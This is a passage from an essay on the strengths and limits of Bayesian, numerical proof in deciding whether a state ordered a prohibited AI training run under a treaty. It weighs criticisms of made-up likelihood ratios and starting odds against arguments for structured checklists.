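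Under a treaty that makes each state responsible for every developer in its jurisdiction, all five items are unnecessary. The inspectors have proved the run and its size, so the state is in breach even if the probability that it ordered the run is 5 per cent. That probability would matter only if the treaty reserved heavier penalties for state direction. If the panel then required a probability above 80 per cent, the heavier penalties would depend on whether the minutes were genuine.

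### Objections to numerical proof

The most obvious objection is that the numbers are made up. In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, the mathematician Meester (2019) criticised Dahlman's analysis of a Dutch murder case. Dahlman had judged one bundle of evidence five times as likely if the defendant was guilty. "Why 5? Why not 25? Why not 2?", Meester asked. The same questions apply to the ratio for the ministry's chips, since no one could show that 3, 1.5 or 6 is right. Using 1.5 instead of 3 lowers the corrected result from 77 to 63 per cent, and using 6 raises it to 87 per cent.

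Meester reports that parties submitted calculations covering a whole case to Dutch courts at least five times in a few years, and that the courts dismissed every one. One court warned that using numbers "creates an impression of objectivity". That danger would be greater in a dispute between states, because a foreign ministry could announce that experts were 93 per cent certain without explaining where the figure came from. The figure could also be wrong even if the arithmetic were correct. Dahlman points out that someone who calculates correctly from a false assumption commits an error of fact, not a probabilistic fallacy.

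The starting odds are just as open to dispute, and they can decide the case:

| Starting probability | All five items | Funding dropped | Minutes also doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 65% | 42% |
| 20% | 93% | 90% | 77% |
| 50% | 98% | 97% | 93% |

Lazic thinks even odds are often a suitable starting point. In this case, a panel using them would assume the government was as likely to be guilty as innocent before seeing any evidence of its role, which is hard to reconcile with placing the burden of proof on the accuser. Starting from a country's reputation would be worse. If a panel started at 50 per cent for China and 5 per cent for the United States, or the reverse, identical evidence could produce opposite findings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry about criminal trials, where higher starting odds for some social groups would make their innocent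 members easier to convict on the same evidence.

Very strong evidence can make the starting probability almost irrelevant. In a 1983 American paternity case, only one unrelated man in 1,121 would have matched the child's genes. According to the encyclopedia's calculation, the probability of fatherhood exceeded 90 per cent for any starting probability above roughly 0.8 per cent. Evidence of a secret order will rarely be as strong as this genetic evidence.

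Dependence between items of evidence is harder to notice than a wrong number, because the original list of ratios doesn't show it. Suppose the panel learned of the chip allocation only from the file that contained the minutes. If the minutes might be forged, the allocation record might be too, and a clever forger would make them consistent. Without the allocation record, the corrected probability falls to 53 per cent.

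The ministry's own files are missing from the evidence, which is a separate problem for the calculation. Lazic suggests discounting an incomplete body of evidence by raising its combined ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the corrected ratio of 13.5 becomes about 3.7 and the probability falls to 48 per cent. The method is mathematically tidy, but the power is another invented number in a calculation already criticised for using them.

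Even a sound statistic can seem an unfair basis for a finding. In a well-known example, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet most people would not convict one picked at random. Similarly, if governments had ordered 80 per cent of past breaches by state-funded developers, that statistic should not be enough to condemn the next government, because it includes no information about what that government did.

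### Why a panel might still do the calculation

Legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that judges compare whole explanations and do not need numbers, which they say are "literally just made up by the decision maker". Lazic answers that judges who compare explanations consistently are already comparing odds, even if they do not write them down. A judge who leaves the numbers out is still judging that chips from a ministry are strong evidence, but that judgment is harder for others to challenge.

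Numbers also show which item of evidence matters most to the case. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) describes decades of work on evidence that relied on changing the inputs to likelihood ratios and observing the results. In this example, before anyone doubts the minutes, removing them lowers the probability from 90 to 69 per cent, more than removing any other item would. After the doubt about forgery, removing them lowers it by only 8 percentage points, while removing the chip allocation lowers it by 24. The inspectors should then stop arguing about the minutes and ask who signed the chip allocation, when, and whether other developers received chips on the same terms.

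As Meester points out, this kind of test is limited because varying the ratios on one list does not show whether another analyst would have drawn up a different list. Two teams working on the same case usually produce very different models. *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging* proposes letting each side build its own model and then comparing them. That would suit a dispute between governments. The accused state could accept the chip records and contest only what they imply, and the panel would see exactly where the two sides disagree.

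Judges disagree about the method. In Hunt and Mostyn (2019), a mathematician and an English High Court judge defend the use of probability in two family cases after the Court of Appeal had criticised it. They argue that the laws of probability help judges avoid contradicting themselves, but don't claim that a full calculation is necessary or sufficient for good fact-finding. Meester similarly uses Bayesian reasoning to help courts with the logic of a case, and adds numbers only when he has a sound basis for them.

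*Combatting Bayesian Criticism* (Hampson, 2026) turns the approach into a checklist of questions for judges, with no numbers. It builds on Mackor's proposal that judges reach a preliminary view in their usual way and then check it with the more structured analysis. Hampson has not yet tested the checklist on judges. Before it votes, a treaty panel could use a similar checklist to ask whether two items of evidence have the same source, how often an innocent government would have done the same thing, and which document would change the result if it were false. It could then publish its answers without a percentage, because governments would quote the percentage and omit the answers.
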